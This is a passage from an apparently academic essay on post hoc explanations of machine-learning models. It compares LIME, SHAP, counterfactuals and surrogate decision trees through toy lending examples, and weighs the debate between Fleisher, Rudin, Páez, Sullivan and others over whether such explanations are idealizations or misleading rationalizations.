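Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model that adds a constant to the shares of the features that are present. For the first lender, this model is 0 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, which is also the second lender's rule. The table compares this model with two LIME-style fits.

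| Steady income | Clean record | First lender's score | Equal-weight fit | Very narrow fit | Sum of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |

No linear rule can match all four scores, so the methods differ only in how they distribute the error among them. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula. The weights are infinite for the case with all the features and the case with none, so the fit must be exact there. SHAP thus shares LIME's false assumption that the features' effects add up.

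Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values by showing that no other additive explanation has three attractive properties at once. The shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These are good reasons to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing a score, but they do not show that the score can be divided. The first lender's features get equal shares because the rule treats them alike, but neither contributes anything to the score without the other.

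### What happens to a missing feature

Most models cannot process an application with the income left blank, so SHAP has to fill in a value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews three common ways to do this. SHAP can insert a fixed baseline value, draw values from the whole population (the marginal method), or draw them from people who match the applicant on the remaining features (the conditional method).

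Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but offer a shortcut that assumes the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal method. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, warns that the shortcut evaluates the model on implausible combinations of feature values that were absent from its training data. For instance, the model might have to score a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, and there is little reason to care about its score for such a person.

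The conditional method has a different drawback, which is that it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose a third lender's score is just *x*₁, and half of its applicants have both a steady income and a clean record while the rest have neither. For an applicant with both, the marginal method gives income a share of 0.5 and the record 0. The conditional method gives them 0.25 each, because knowing either one is enough to work out the score. Half the credit therefore goes to the record, which misdescribes how the lender decides, although it correctly reflects what someone can infer from a credit record.

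Researchers have not settled which version to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that some recommend the marginal version for almost every purpose, while others prefer the conditional version in risk management, where features are often strongly correlated. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the conditional version is very sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive results. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP, the form of SHAP that works on any model, uses the marginal version by default. Two charts labelled "SHAP" may therefore measure different things about the same loan.

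### Reporting combinations

An obvious remedy for the two-lender problem is to report interactions between features. For two features, the interaction is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the first lender and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the second, so reporting it shows the difference between the lenders.

Several variants of SHAP now report interactions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) lists SHAP interaction values, Faith-Shap and k-SII among them, and the software library shapiq computes such measures for any model. Much of the current work is about the computation, which takes a lot of processing. Even ordinary Shapley values for 20 features involve more than a million possible sets of features, so software usually works from a sample of those sets. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction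 terms to KernelSHAP's regression, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) covers ways to estimate the interactions. The interactions are also hard to interpret, since 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

An interaction value can also be ambiguous. Oh points out that it may be the same in two different cases. In one, a rule accepts either of two features and the person has both, so each feature can substitute for the other. In the other, a rule requires both features and the person has only one, so the missing feature prevents the other from having an effect.

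Oh's own method therefore labels each feature by comparing its effect alone with its effect alongside the applicant's other features. At the first lender, income alone adds nothing, but it adds 1 to the score of someone with a clean record, so its label is "amplified". At the second lender, income adds 0.5 either way, so its label is "standalone". The other labels cover features that are inactive, redundant, or switched off by an unmet condition, and features whose effect changes direction when combined with the others.

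Oh tried this on eight real datasets with six kinds of model. Between 45 and 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. This suggests that the two lenders illustrate a common problem, though the exact share depends on the smallest effect a user decides to count. Oh does not claim that the method detects interactions more accurately than existing measures, and in tests on fitted models it was slightly worse at finding which features interact.

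### Counterfactuals look for the nearest different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactuals, such as the salary that would have secured a loan. To find one, the software searches for an altered application *x*′ that minimizes

λ · (*m*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *y*′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes missing it, and the second penalizes moving far from the real application *x*. The software increases λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. For the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much it typically varies, then summing the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to explain in a letter.

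A counterfactual can be simply true of the model, unlike the coefficients from LIME or SHAP, because the software has run the model on the altered application. An applicant with both features can learn that without the steady income, the first lender would have given them 0 and the second 0.5. But a lender that considered only income would also have given them 0, so the applicant still doesn't know whether the credit record mattered to the first lender.

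A feature that an explanation leaves out may still affect the model's predictions, as Wachter and colleagues show. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and their race. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. In their final version, the changes for the black students included being white, while those for the white students involved only the exam score. Both sets of explanations came from the same network, so the absence of race from the white students' explanations was no evidence that race was irrelevant.

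These counterfactuals rest on the false assumption that one feature can change while the rest stay the same, which concerns the applicant's life more than the model. Someone whose salary rises sharply has probably changed jobs, and if the model also uses time with the current employer, the new application may fail too. Wachter and colleagues admit that they treat the features as independent, but argue that this is reasonable for finding errors in a person's data. They seem right, because a bank that has recorded the wrong salary may have recorded everything else correctly. The assumption is less reasonable for recourse, where the applicant has to change something in the real world.

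### A decision tree for the whole model

A global surrogate imitates the opaque model on every input it might receive. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes how to extract a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes/no questions. The method first estimates what typical inputs look like. It then generates new inputs, runs the opaque model on them, and picks the question that best separates the model's different answers. It generates more inputs for one of the resulting branches to pick the next question, and repeats this step until the tree reaches a set size.

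Bastani and colleagues claim that if the tree is a good approximation, it "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) likewise holds that people can interpret a surrogate in place of the original model when the two are similar enough. Both claims rest on the false assumption that models with the same outputs must work in the same way.

The first lender is a counterexample. It multiplies two numbers, one for income and one for credit record, without putting either first. Two different decision trees match it in every case. One tests income first, returns 0 if the applicant fails, and otherwise tests the credit record. The other tests the record first. The first tree makes income look like the main requirement, while the second makes it look secondary.

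The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted also varied. They extracted ten from a model that predicts diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. When the software generated 2,000 inputs for each question, an average of 52 per cent of the corresponding questions were identical. With 20,000 inputs, the average was 67 per cent. The averages for an earlier method were only 22 and 25 per cent. The diabetes model was a poor predictor, with a score of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so doctors would have learned more about the model than about diabetes even from a completely faithful tree.

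A linear rule can also serve as a global surrogate. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez warns that if developers keep only the features that individually correlate with the output, the surrogate may miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a model flags any application whose stated address differs from the one on the credit file. Neither address predicts a flag by itself, so the surrogate might omit both. Páez still thinks simple global surrogates give non-experts a better basic grasp of a model than explanations of single outputs do, and recommends at least combining the two.

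### Settings the applicant never sees

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, are different ways of removing features and measuring what changes. They combined parts of these methods to make more than 60 new ones. Anyone using these methods has to choose one and its settings, and the resulting chart seldom shows those choices. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report with their results.

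The choice of baseline can change an explanation. Sarpong and Commey show this with the same multiplication rule that the first lender uses. If the baseline is someone with neither the income nor the record, the successful applicant's income and record each get half the credit. If the baseline is someone with the income but not the record, the record gets all the credit. Both calculations are correct. For images, developers often use an all-black baseline, so SHAP gives no credit to pixels that are already black, however much the model relies on them.

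The width of the neighbourhood matters just as much for LIME. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, note that the version for tabular data sets it to 0.75 without justification. When they explained a model that classifies wines, a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero, and a width of 100 changed the features' order of importance.

The distance measure has a similar effect on counterfactuals. One of the law students had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. When Wachter and colleagues used ordinary squared distance, the student needed an average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an LSAT score of 20.6. The search mostly changed the grades because they vary over a much smaller range than the exam scores. With the measure they recommend, the student could keep the same grades but needed 34.9 on the exam. Páez says there is no principled way to decide which measure is right in a given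 case.

The number of features to show is also a choice. Ribeiro and colleagues used a fixed cap and left how to choose it to later work. If the first lender's software can show only one feature, it has to break the tie between income and credit record, and the applicant will not learn that there was a tie. A bank's one-word reason, "income", could easily have arisen this way.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that explanations of AI outputs are almost never unique, and ask what makes one better than another. For a loan, the lender usually gets to decide. A lender that would rather talk about income than credit records can compare the applicant with someone who has a clean record but no steady income. The explanation will then attribute the decision entirely to income, without any error in the arithmetic.

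## Are these explanations idealizations or rationalizations?

A person who rationalizes a decision gives a respectable reason for it that was not the real one. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a manager who turns down a technical improvement, citing lack of money, but is really worried about how it would affect their own role. Lack of money can be a good reason, but a colleague who finds the money has wasted the effort, because the manager will still say no.

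A rejected loan applicant who is told that the reason was "income" may be in the same position as that colleague. If the model's output depended on the postcode, the explanation is misleading even if nobody at the bank meant to deceive anyone, and a higher salary will not help. Some critics think post hoc explanations are rationalizations by their nature. Defenders reply that these explanations misdescribe AI models much as the ideal gas law misdescribes gases, and that people can still learn from the explanations.

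### The charge of "ersatz understanding"

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue against requiring medical AI to come with explanations. Their main criticism is of post hoc explanations, which come from a second algorithm that developers fit to the outputs of the opaque model that makes the diagnoses. The reasons this second algorithm gives may have had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Babic and colleagues therefore call the apparent benefit "fool's gold", because users get only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better than before. The criticism does not apply to interpretable models, such as a short decision tree, which show people the same rule that produces the output.

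Babic and colleagues expect these explanations to do practical harm. After a wrong diagnosis, the explanation may mislead investigators, because it only approximates the function that produced the error. Doctors may also work a simple explanation into a story that fits their existing beliefs. Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers, who can use many approximations of a model to form hypotheses and then test them.

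Babic and Cohen (2023) later brought the objection into legal scholarship. They describe explanation algorithms as "insincere-by-design" and attribute the problem to the explanations being post hoc. The legal scholar Nicholson Price endorsed their account in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* (2025). But being post hoc cannot be the whole problem, because a fire investigator's report is also written after the fire and did nothing to cause it, yet it may correctly identify faulty wiring as the cause. If explanations of AI models are worse than the investigator's report, it must be because they are false or true only by luck.

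### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal the original, so nobody would need the original any more. If a five-line rule gave the same output as a bank's neural network for every possible applicant, the bank could use the rule and discard the network. If the bank keeps the network because it is more accurate, the rule must give a different output for some applicants.

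Rudin's argument works well against surrogates. A surrogate gives an answer for every input in its range, so a perfect one could replace the original model. Other explanations cover much less. The imaginary lender multiplies its two answers, so an applicant scores 1 with both a steady income and a clean credit record, and 0 otherwise. "Without the steady income, you would have scored 0" is completely true of a successful applicant, but it could not replace the lender's model because it gives no answer for anyone else. An explanation can be true but incomplete, so Rudin's argument does not show that every explanation must be false.

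Rudin also argues that even a good surrogate does not deserve trust. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and users who cannot tell whether a given explanation is correct cannot know whether to trust it or the model behind it. How much this matters depends on whether users can tell where the errors are. The ideal gas law is also wrong for many gases under many conditions, but engineers rely on it because they can work out when it fails. Rudin's surrogate would be much less worrying if users knew that all its errors were about, say, applicants over 80.

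A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features, and Rudin considers this the more important point. Her example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them even after controlling for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A surrogate can give weight to race because of such a correlation, even if the original model does not use race as an input.

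A rule can match most of a model's outputs and still be wrong about what they are based on. In an imaginary case, a risk model flags everyone with three or more past arrests, regardless of where they live. Of 100 people, 50 live in the east of a city and 50 in the west, and 45 of the easterners but only 5 of the westerners have that many arrests. The rule "flag anyone from the east" then matches the model's output for 90 of the 100 people. But it is wrong about the basis for every output, since moving an easterner to the west would never change the result. Rudin would prefer to call such rules "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

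LIME would probably not make this mistake. It changes features separately and runs the model on the altered copies, so it would show that changing the address had no effect. But this requires running the model on invented people, and journalists studying a company's secret product usually have only its scores for real people. Rudin's example is therefore strong evidence against inferring which features a model uses from its past outputs, but weaker evidence against methods that experiment on the model.

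### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher gave the objection its name and tried to state it in its most defensible form. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. Explanations of opaque models are themselves models that compute a different function from the original.
2. They match the original's outputs imperfectly.
3. If an explanation computes a different function and matches the outputs imperfectly, it probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.
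4. Therefore, these explanations do not give a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion that people may understand a little, but not enough for the explanations' intended purposes, is weaker than the one Babic and colleagues draw. Fleisher thinks the change helps the critics, because the weaker conclusion is easier to defend and, if true, would still be a serious objection to the explanations.

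He grants the first two premises. LIME fits a straight-line rule to a network that doesn't use one, and he accepts Rudin's point that a perfect copy would make the network unnecessary. So he has to deny that these two faults prevent understanding, and he defends this with examples from science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, so it relates pressure to volume differently from the forces in a real gas, and its predictions are imperfect. The game-theory model of food sharing among vampire bats is even less realistic, since it assumes an infinite, asexual population. Yet students of both models seem to gain some understanding from them.

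Fleisher holds that people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns, and they can use that information. He treats this as sufficient for understanding but leaves room for other ways to understand. On the account of causation he adopts, one thing causes another if changing only the first changes the second across a variety of circumstances. In this sense, a steady income causes the multiplying lender's score, though only for people with clean records. The explanation must therefore give correct information about what depends on what, but it doesn't have to work in the same way as the model.

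The examples from physics and biology show that an explanation can have both faults and still provide understanding, but they don't show how often explanations of AI models succeed. Because the third premise is qualified by "probably", it would still be true if most explanations with both faults were worthless and the gas law were an exception. Fleisher therefore needs a closer connection between LIME and the gas law, and he looks for it in three features that idealizations have and mere mistakes often lack.

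### Is LIME like the gas law?

Simplicity is the easiest of these to establish. A person with enough time could work out LIME's linear rule with pen and paper, and the software usually presents it as a short bar chart or a picture with most of the image greyed out. Fleisher concedes that this proves little by itself, because anyone can invent an even simpler model that is obviously false, such as "the bank approves everybody." He claims only that if a model already predicts well and has other scientific virtues, a deliberate distortion that makes it simpler is some evidence of idealization. That seems right, but it means that nearly all the evidence for idealization comes from the model's success, which somebody has to establish separately.

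The second feature is flagging, which Fleisher takes from Strevens and Elgin. An idealized model can set a factor to an openly false value, such as zero attraction between molecules, to signal that it can be ignored. LIME does something similar when it greys out part of a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME greyed out the animals and left the snow visible, because the classifier had learned to rely on the snow in its training pictures of wolves. The developers could see that it would fail on a wolf in a meadow. The explanation was false about how the network calculates but right about what the output depended on, which anyone could confirm by removing the snow and running the classifier again.

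However, flagging depends on the audience noticing that the value is false. Every physicist knows that molecules attract each other, so nobody learning the gas law in a physics course takes the zero as a discovery about molecules. But a zero beside "postcode" on a loan explanation looks like an ordinary fact. Fleisher answers a different worry, that the zeros in physics lie at the end of a continuous range and the simple law follows from the complex one as a special case. He replies that Strevens requires neither. This is fair to Strevens, but it does not help a reader who has no reason to doubt that the zero is literal.

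LIME also leaves out features whether or not they matter, because its users limit how many it can show. With a limit of one, the display for the multiplying lender has to omit a feature that matters as much as the one it shows. A physicist, by contrast, ignores the attraction between molecules because it hardly affects the pressure. LIME's display doesn't show whether the missing feature was unimportant or ranked second.

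Even with correct flagging, people may learn little about what remains. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one highlighting the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first would think the network had good grounds for its answer, but the map shows only which region of the photograph the network used.

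Fleisher's third feature is a focus on one causal pattern at the expense of others. The bat model leaves out chance and sexual reproduction because they do make a difference and would obscure the effect of returned favours. Similarly, LIME considers only small changes to an application, so it may treat a feature as unimportant even though a large enough change to it would alter the result. Fleisher argues that this focus serves people's needs, since an applicant can do more with the news that a slightly higher income would have helped than with a description of what would happen if they had taken out many more loans.

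This works for some applicants and not for others. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 and refuses everyone else. For someone who earns 29,000, a small change in income can change the decision, which shows that income is what matters. For someone who earns 15,000, a neighbourhood that stops at 20,000 contains only refusals, so the fitted line is flat and income gets a weight of zero. The zero is locally accurate, since no small rise in income would help. But the applicant will take it to mean that income is irrelevant, when it is the only thing this lender considers.

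With the multiplying lender, much depends on LIME's settings. The very narrow fit correctly predicts what happens when a successful applicant loses one feature. Its score of −1 for a person with neither feature is absurd but harmless as long as nobody uses the rule for such people, so this fit is a fair example of an idealization. But an applicant who relies on the equal-weight fit will expect losing a job to lower the score by only half a point, and will be as badly misled as the manager's colleague. The software and the lender are the same in both cases, so "idealization" and "rationalization" cannot be labels for whole methods.

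### What Fleisher does and does not claim

Sullivan objects that Fleisher argues "on the level of ideals", showing that LIME is meant to identify the factors that make a difference and distort only the others, but not that it succeeds. Many failed scientific models were meant to do the same. Fleisher could accept most of this. He writes that the distortions are idealizations "at least in cases where things go well", and he admits that successful uses may currently be rare. LIME and SHAP sometimes rank different features as most important to the same output, and people can construct models for which both methods give misleading explanations. Fleisher claims only that there is no reason in principle to give up on the research.

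If so, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Babic and colleagues say that users are *likely* to get a false impression of understanding, and Fleisher's argument is compatible with most users getting one. He refutes the stronger idea that an explanation is worthless just because it works differently from the original model. A doctor or judge considering a particular explanation learns very little from knowing that explanations of its kind can succeed.

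Fleisher (2023) also applied the comparison with science to methods that disagree. Scientists sometimes use incompatible models of the same thing for different purposes, and some disagreements in AI look similar. For a successful applicant to the multiplying lender, a narrow LIME fit gives each feature a weight of nearly 1, while SHAP gives each a share of 0.5. Both can be right, because LIME's number describes what would happen if the applicant lost that feature, and SHAP's divides the credit for the score. But if two explanations imply different results for the same altered application, at least one of them is wrong, and running the model will show which.

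Hatherley and colleagues instead defend post hoc explanations by pointing out that human experts often can't describe the process that led to their judgments, and that people rely on the experts' explanations anyway. Those explanations can also be biased and make listeners overconfident, so it is unclear why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

The comparison is good but limited, because patients and loan applicants want to know different things. When a radiologist points to a shadow on a scan, the patient mostly wants to know about the lung, and another doctor can look at the shadow and judge whether it indicates disease. It hardly matters whether the radiologist noticed the shadow first. A refused applicant wants to know about the model itself, because its output decided the case, and a plausible reason why people in general fail to repay loans would not explain that output.

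### The same comparison with the opposite lesson

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compared these explanations with scientific models before Fleisher did. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, they called scientific modelling the closest analogue to most work in the field, and took this as a warning, because a scientific model is useful to an expert who knows where it holds. Newton's physics is good enough for most everyday engineering, but the designers of satellite navigation know that their system would not be accurate enough if they ignored general relativity. A customer who receives a simplified model of a bank's network does not know where that model holds.

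Mittelstadt and colleagues use the philosopher Mary Hesse's division of a model's properties into three groups: those that match the thing the model represents, those that don't, and those nobody knows about yet. In the ideal gas model, the way pressure rises with temperature belongs to the first group and the lack of attraction between molecules to the second. To trust a model, they say, a person needs to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. For the recipient of a typical LIME chart, almost all of the chart's properties belong to the third group.

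They borrow an example about insects to show how easily a list of weights can mislead. Suppose you believe a creature is a bee because someone has told you it has six legs and four wings. If you then hear that it has three wings, you will probably conclude that it lost one. If you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs *and* no wings. A linear explanation of your belief has to give wings one weight and legs another, as if losing a wing made the same difference however many wings were left and however many legs the creature had. An entomologist would see this mistake at once, but few people know a bank's model well enough to notice a similar one.

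Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactuals for people outside the field, a method they had proposed the year before. The software can compute exactly what the model does with an altered application, so users need not worry about the quality of an approximation. They admit that a single altered application may have little to do with what the person wanted to know. Sullivan adds that counterfactual methods idealize too, because they have to select a few alternatives from many and treat those as the ones that matter.

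Páez responded that the parallel with scientific models should count in favour of these explanations, since scientific models adapted to their users are an indirect way to understand the world. But he also requires that an explanatory model be "absolutely transparent" about its limitations. Fleisher thinks that Mittelstadt and colleagues underestimate how much people can learn from idealized models, though he agrees that counterfactuals are promising. All three largely agree on the central question of fact, since they accept that a simplified model can help someone who knows its limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that the customer will know them, and the examples from physics don't remove that doubt, because they all concern people who have studied physics.

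### Where the comparison is weakest

A gas is part of nature, whereas LIME's target is another model. Fleisher answers the worry that we might never know whether an explanation is true by saying that scientists are in the same position, since they have access to the evolution of bats or the climate only through models. But developers have an advantage over these scientists that he does not make much of, because they can change an input and rerun the network as often as they like.

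On the other hand, Páez argues that there may be no single correct simplification. Training methods can produce many simple models that imitate a network about equally well but use different features and weights, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. In his view, no known fact about the network determines which simple model is right.

This seems true of only some claims. The two decision trees that match the multiplying lender apply their tests in different orders, and neither order is correct because the lender itself doesn't use one. But a successful applicant who loses the steady income will score 0, and a simple model that implies otherwise is wrong. The Rashomon effect therefore gives people a reason to distrust what a surrogate suggests about a network's internal organisation, but a much weaker reason to distrust well-tested claims about what happens when an input changes.

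Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, find a more serious difference. They agree with Fleisher that nothing in principle prevents a simplified model of a network from giving some genuine understanding. But scientists who simplify a physical process choose what to leave out, so they have a reasonable idea of when it will matter. Knoks and Raleigh say we lack "an independent grip" on a neural network. We want an explanation because we don't know how the network gets from input to output, so we can't say what the simple model leaves out or when the omission might matter. They have since written a journal article on the subject, *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (Knoks and Raleigh 2025).

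Developers can measure how often a surrogate disagrees with the network, but this only partly makes up for the lack of theory. If the ideal gas law is accurate for carbon dioxide at 10 litres and at 20, a physicist can be confident that it is accurate at 15, because the error shrinks steadily as the gas spreads out. Developers have no similar theory to show that a surrogate which matches a network at salaries of 20,000 and 30,000 will match it at 25,000. They also cannot test every possible application. Twenty yes/no features allow 1,048,576 applications, so a sample of 5,000 covers less than half of one per cent of them. Such a sample can give a good estimate of how often the surrogate fails among applications of the kind sampled, but it may not reveal a small group of applicants for whom the surrogate nearly always fails.

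The bat model shows that a simplification can be legitimate without a formula for its error. Biologists knew about kinship and chance before they left them out, so they could look for their effects. Developers may not know there is anything to look for until they discover that their classifier relies on the snow behind the wolves, which puts them in a similar position to the biologists.

Knoks and Raleigh also discuss an argument by the philosopher Juan Durán, who compares post hoc explanations with Ptolemy's astronomy. From the earth, Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards. Ptolemy's model places the earth at rest and reproduces this motion with circles upon circles, but it actually appears because the earth overtakes Mars as both orbit the sun. Durán wants some formal connection between an explanation and the network before anyone treats the explanation as an account of the network.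 Knoks and Raleigh add that similarities are too easy to find unless someone says what kind of connection is needed.

Ptolemy's model predicted positions in the sky fairly well, but it fails when we ask what would happen if things were different. If the earth stopped in its orbit, Mars would no longer appear to turn back, but in Ptolemy's model the earth is already at rest and Mars turns back anyway. An explanation of a bank's network can fail in the same way, as the rule about people from the east of the city does, even though it agreed with the risk model 90 times out of 100. At least for understanding a single decision, an explanation may have the connection Durán asks for if it correctly predicts what the network would do with altered inputs. Its structure need not be similar to the network's.

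Sullivan observes that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealizations lie, while many people who receive explanations of AI models don't know how machine learning works. They may not realise that the explanations are simplified. A student who believes the gas law without qualification will sooner or later learn otherwise from a teacher or a measurement, but a customer who has only a single letter from a bank will probably never find out that its explanation was simplified. Even a sentence such as "this chart is accurate only for applicants similar to you" would help, if the bank had checked that it was true.

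### Páez's case for simple global models

Páez agrees that these explanations are false but doubts that "idealization" is the right word for them. He discusses toy surrogate models, his name for global surrogates simple enough for a non-expert to follow, such as short decision trees. He argues that they are not Galilean idealizations, which scientists intend to correct later, because nobody intends to correct a toy surrogate. Restoring all the missing detail would turn it into the opaque model it was supposed to explain. Rudin uses nearly the same observation to argue against surrogates. Páez also argues that toy surrogates are not minimalist idealizations, which have to identify the true difference-makers, because several equally accurate trees may pick out different ones.

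He proposes treating them as tools and judging them by what people can do with them. On this view, a toy surrogate gives objectual understanding of the whole system even if it isn't true. A person has this understanding if they can recognise the model's main features, see how combinations of inputs lead to outputs, and connect both with what they know from life or work. The surrogate must also approximate the opaque model reasonably well, and tests with real users must show that people can follow it.

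Páez's main example is the decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees. The forest classified patients as being at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes from their medications, diagnoses and personal details. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez thinks patients would gain the most from the tree. They could see that lowering their cholesterol and smoking less together make a considerable difference to the classification, and that age and an underactive thyroid, which they can't do much about, raise the risk in combination with other factors.

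The example has several weaknesses. The forest predicted diabetes poorly, and the tree did worse. Since equally accurate trees can contain different questions, two patients given different trees might draw different lessons. The user study tested whether people could read the tree, but someone who reads it perfectly can still be wrong about the forest wherever their predictions differ. And a patient who gives up smoking presumably wants to avoid diabetes, not just a high-risk label. Páez acknowledges that toy surrogates do not supply the causal knowledge this would require, and offers them as a first step towards it.

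Two of his other examples hardly support the case for surrogates. One is a list of rules for predicting strokes, and the other is a checklist that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The checklist uses only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, and it performed about as well as random forests with 64 features. But its makers built it from court records, not to imitate a particular opaque model. A court with such a checklist doesn't need the random forest, so it has no opaque model to explain.

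Páez also claims that local explanations depend on global ones, because he thinks people cannot reason properly about what would have happened otherwise just by changing inputs and watching the output. A decision tree gives them the framework they need, because each branch shows what the result would be for a different kind of person.

This is partly right. An applicant who knows only that 4,000 more in salary would have been enough cannot tell whether it would also be enough for a neighbour, or for the same applicant with twice the debt. But the branches of the tree show only what the tree would do. If a patient wants to know whether lower cholesterol would change the forest's classification, the tree gives a possible answer, but someone still has to change the cholesterol entry and run the forest to check it. In that respect the global explanation depends on the local one. A patient who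 has seen the result of that change knows something true about the forest that a patient with only the tree may get wrong.

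## How can one tell a useful simplification from a misleading one?

In the Netherlands, nitrogen from traffic and farms damages protected natural areas, so anyone who wants a permit for a road or a cattle shed has to calculate how much nitrogen the project will add. Until the start of 2022, the official calculator counted nitrogen from a road only if it landed within 5 kilometres, but had no such limit for farms.

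Sullivan contrasts this limit with the ideal gas law. Both are false, yet physicists have kept the gas law for nearly two centuries, while the Dutch dropped the limit because it put too much of the blame on farms. She asks what makes the difference, since explanations of AI models might resemble either one.

She describes the limit as a way to save computing effort in a model of how nitrogen spreads. RIVM, the institute that maintains the Dutch models, gives a different account. In *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen*, Roest, van der Maas and colleagues (2021) call the limit a policy choice and see no technical obstacle to calculating further. They say it applied only to permits for individual projects, while RIVM's national monitoring followed traffic nitrogen across the whole country. The government had offered a partly technical defence in a 2020 answer to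 the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. It said that the road model allows for noise barriers and road height, which the general model ignores, but should not be used over arbitrarily long distances.

Whether the 5-kilometre limit does any harm depends on the question. In an example from Roest and colleagues, a low source such as traffic adds about 53 moles of nitrogen per hectare each year at a distance of 50 metres, and only 0.03 at 5 kilometres. The limit is therefore safe for finding out which field suffers most. But the area grows quickly with distance, and only 6 per cent of the nitrogen from that source comes down within 5 kilometres, so an estimate of how much the road adds in total would miss the other 94 per cent.

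Deciding on a permit means answering something closer to the second question. The Raad van State's *Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren* (2021) summarises a case about a motorway near Arnhem. The highest administrative court pointed out that European law requires complete and precise conclusions about harm to protected areas, and found that the minister had not properly explained why the calculation stopped at 5 kilometres for roads but not for livestock farms. The government then adopted a limit of 25 kilometres. *Afkapgrens van 25 kilometer voor stikstofneerslag blijft overeind*, from the farming news outlet Agraaf, reports that the court accepted this limit in 2023 as consistent with the best scientific knowledge. The new limit still leaves out most of the nitrogen, since only 11 per cent of the traffic's share comes down within 20 kilometres.

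### Purpose, practice and presentation

Sullivan's SIDEs framework ("Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'") takes researchers through a series of questions about an explanation method. The method fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages do not fit together.

Researchers begin with a method's purpose, because it determines which errors are acceptable. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model, but Sullivan points out that trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people trust a decision only once they can follow the reasons. A method might satisfy those patients but be useless to people who need reasons. Similarly, a counterfactual that changes one feature and holds the rest fixed may show how a model behaves without being good advice.

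The next stage is the idealization practice, meaning the kind of simplification the method makes and the justification for it. As a working hypothesis, Sullivan treats LIME and SHAP as minimalist idealizations, which are allowed to distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She is not sure this category is right, because scientists usually drop local details to reach a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts a model's general behaviour to describe it near one case. Sullivan suggests that this may be a new practice of "hasty generalization". But she warns that researchers can't justify a method just by naming a new category for it, and would still have to show why the practice is legitimate.

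Each idealization practice has ideals, the values behind it, and rules, which turn those values into tests. The ideals of minimalist idealization are simplicity and isolating the factors that make a difference. The last stage concerns what the user sees, because a method can pass every technical test and still mislead people. Sullivan therefore wants researchers to ask users what they think an explanation is for and where it stops applying.

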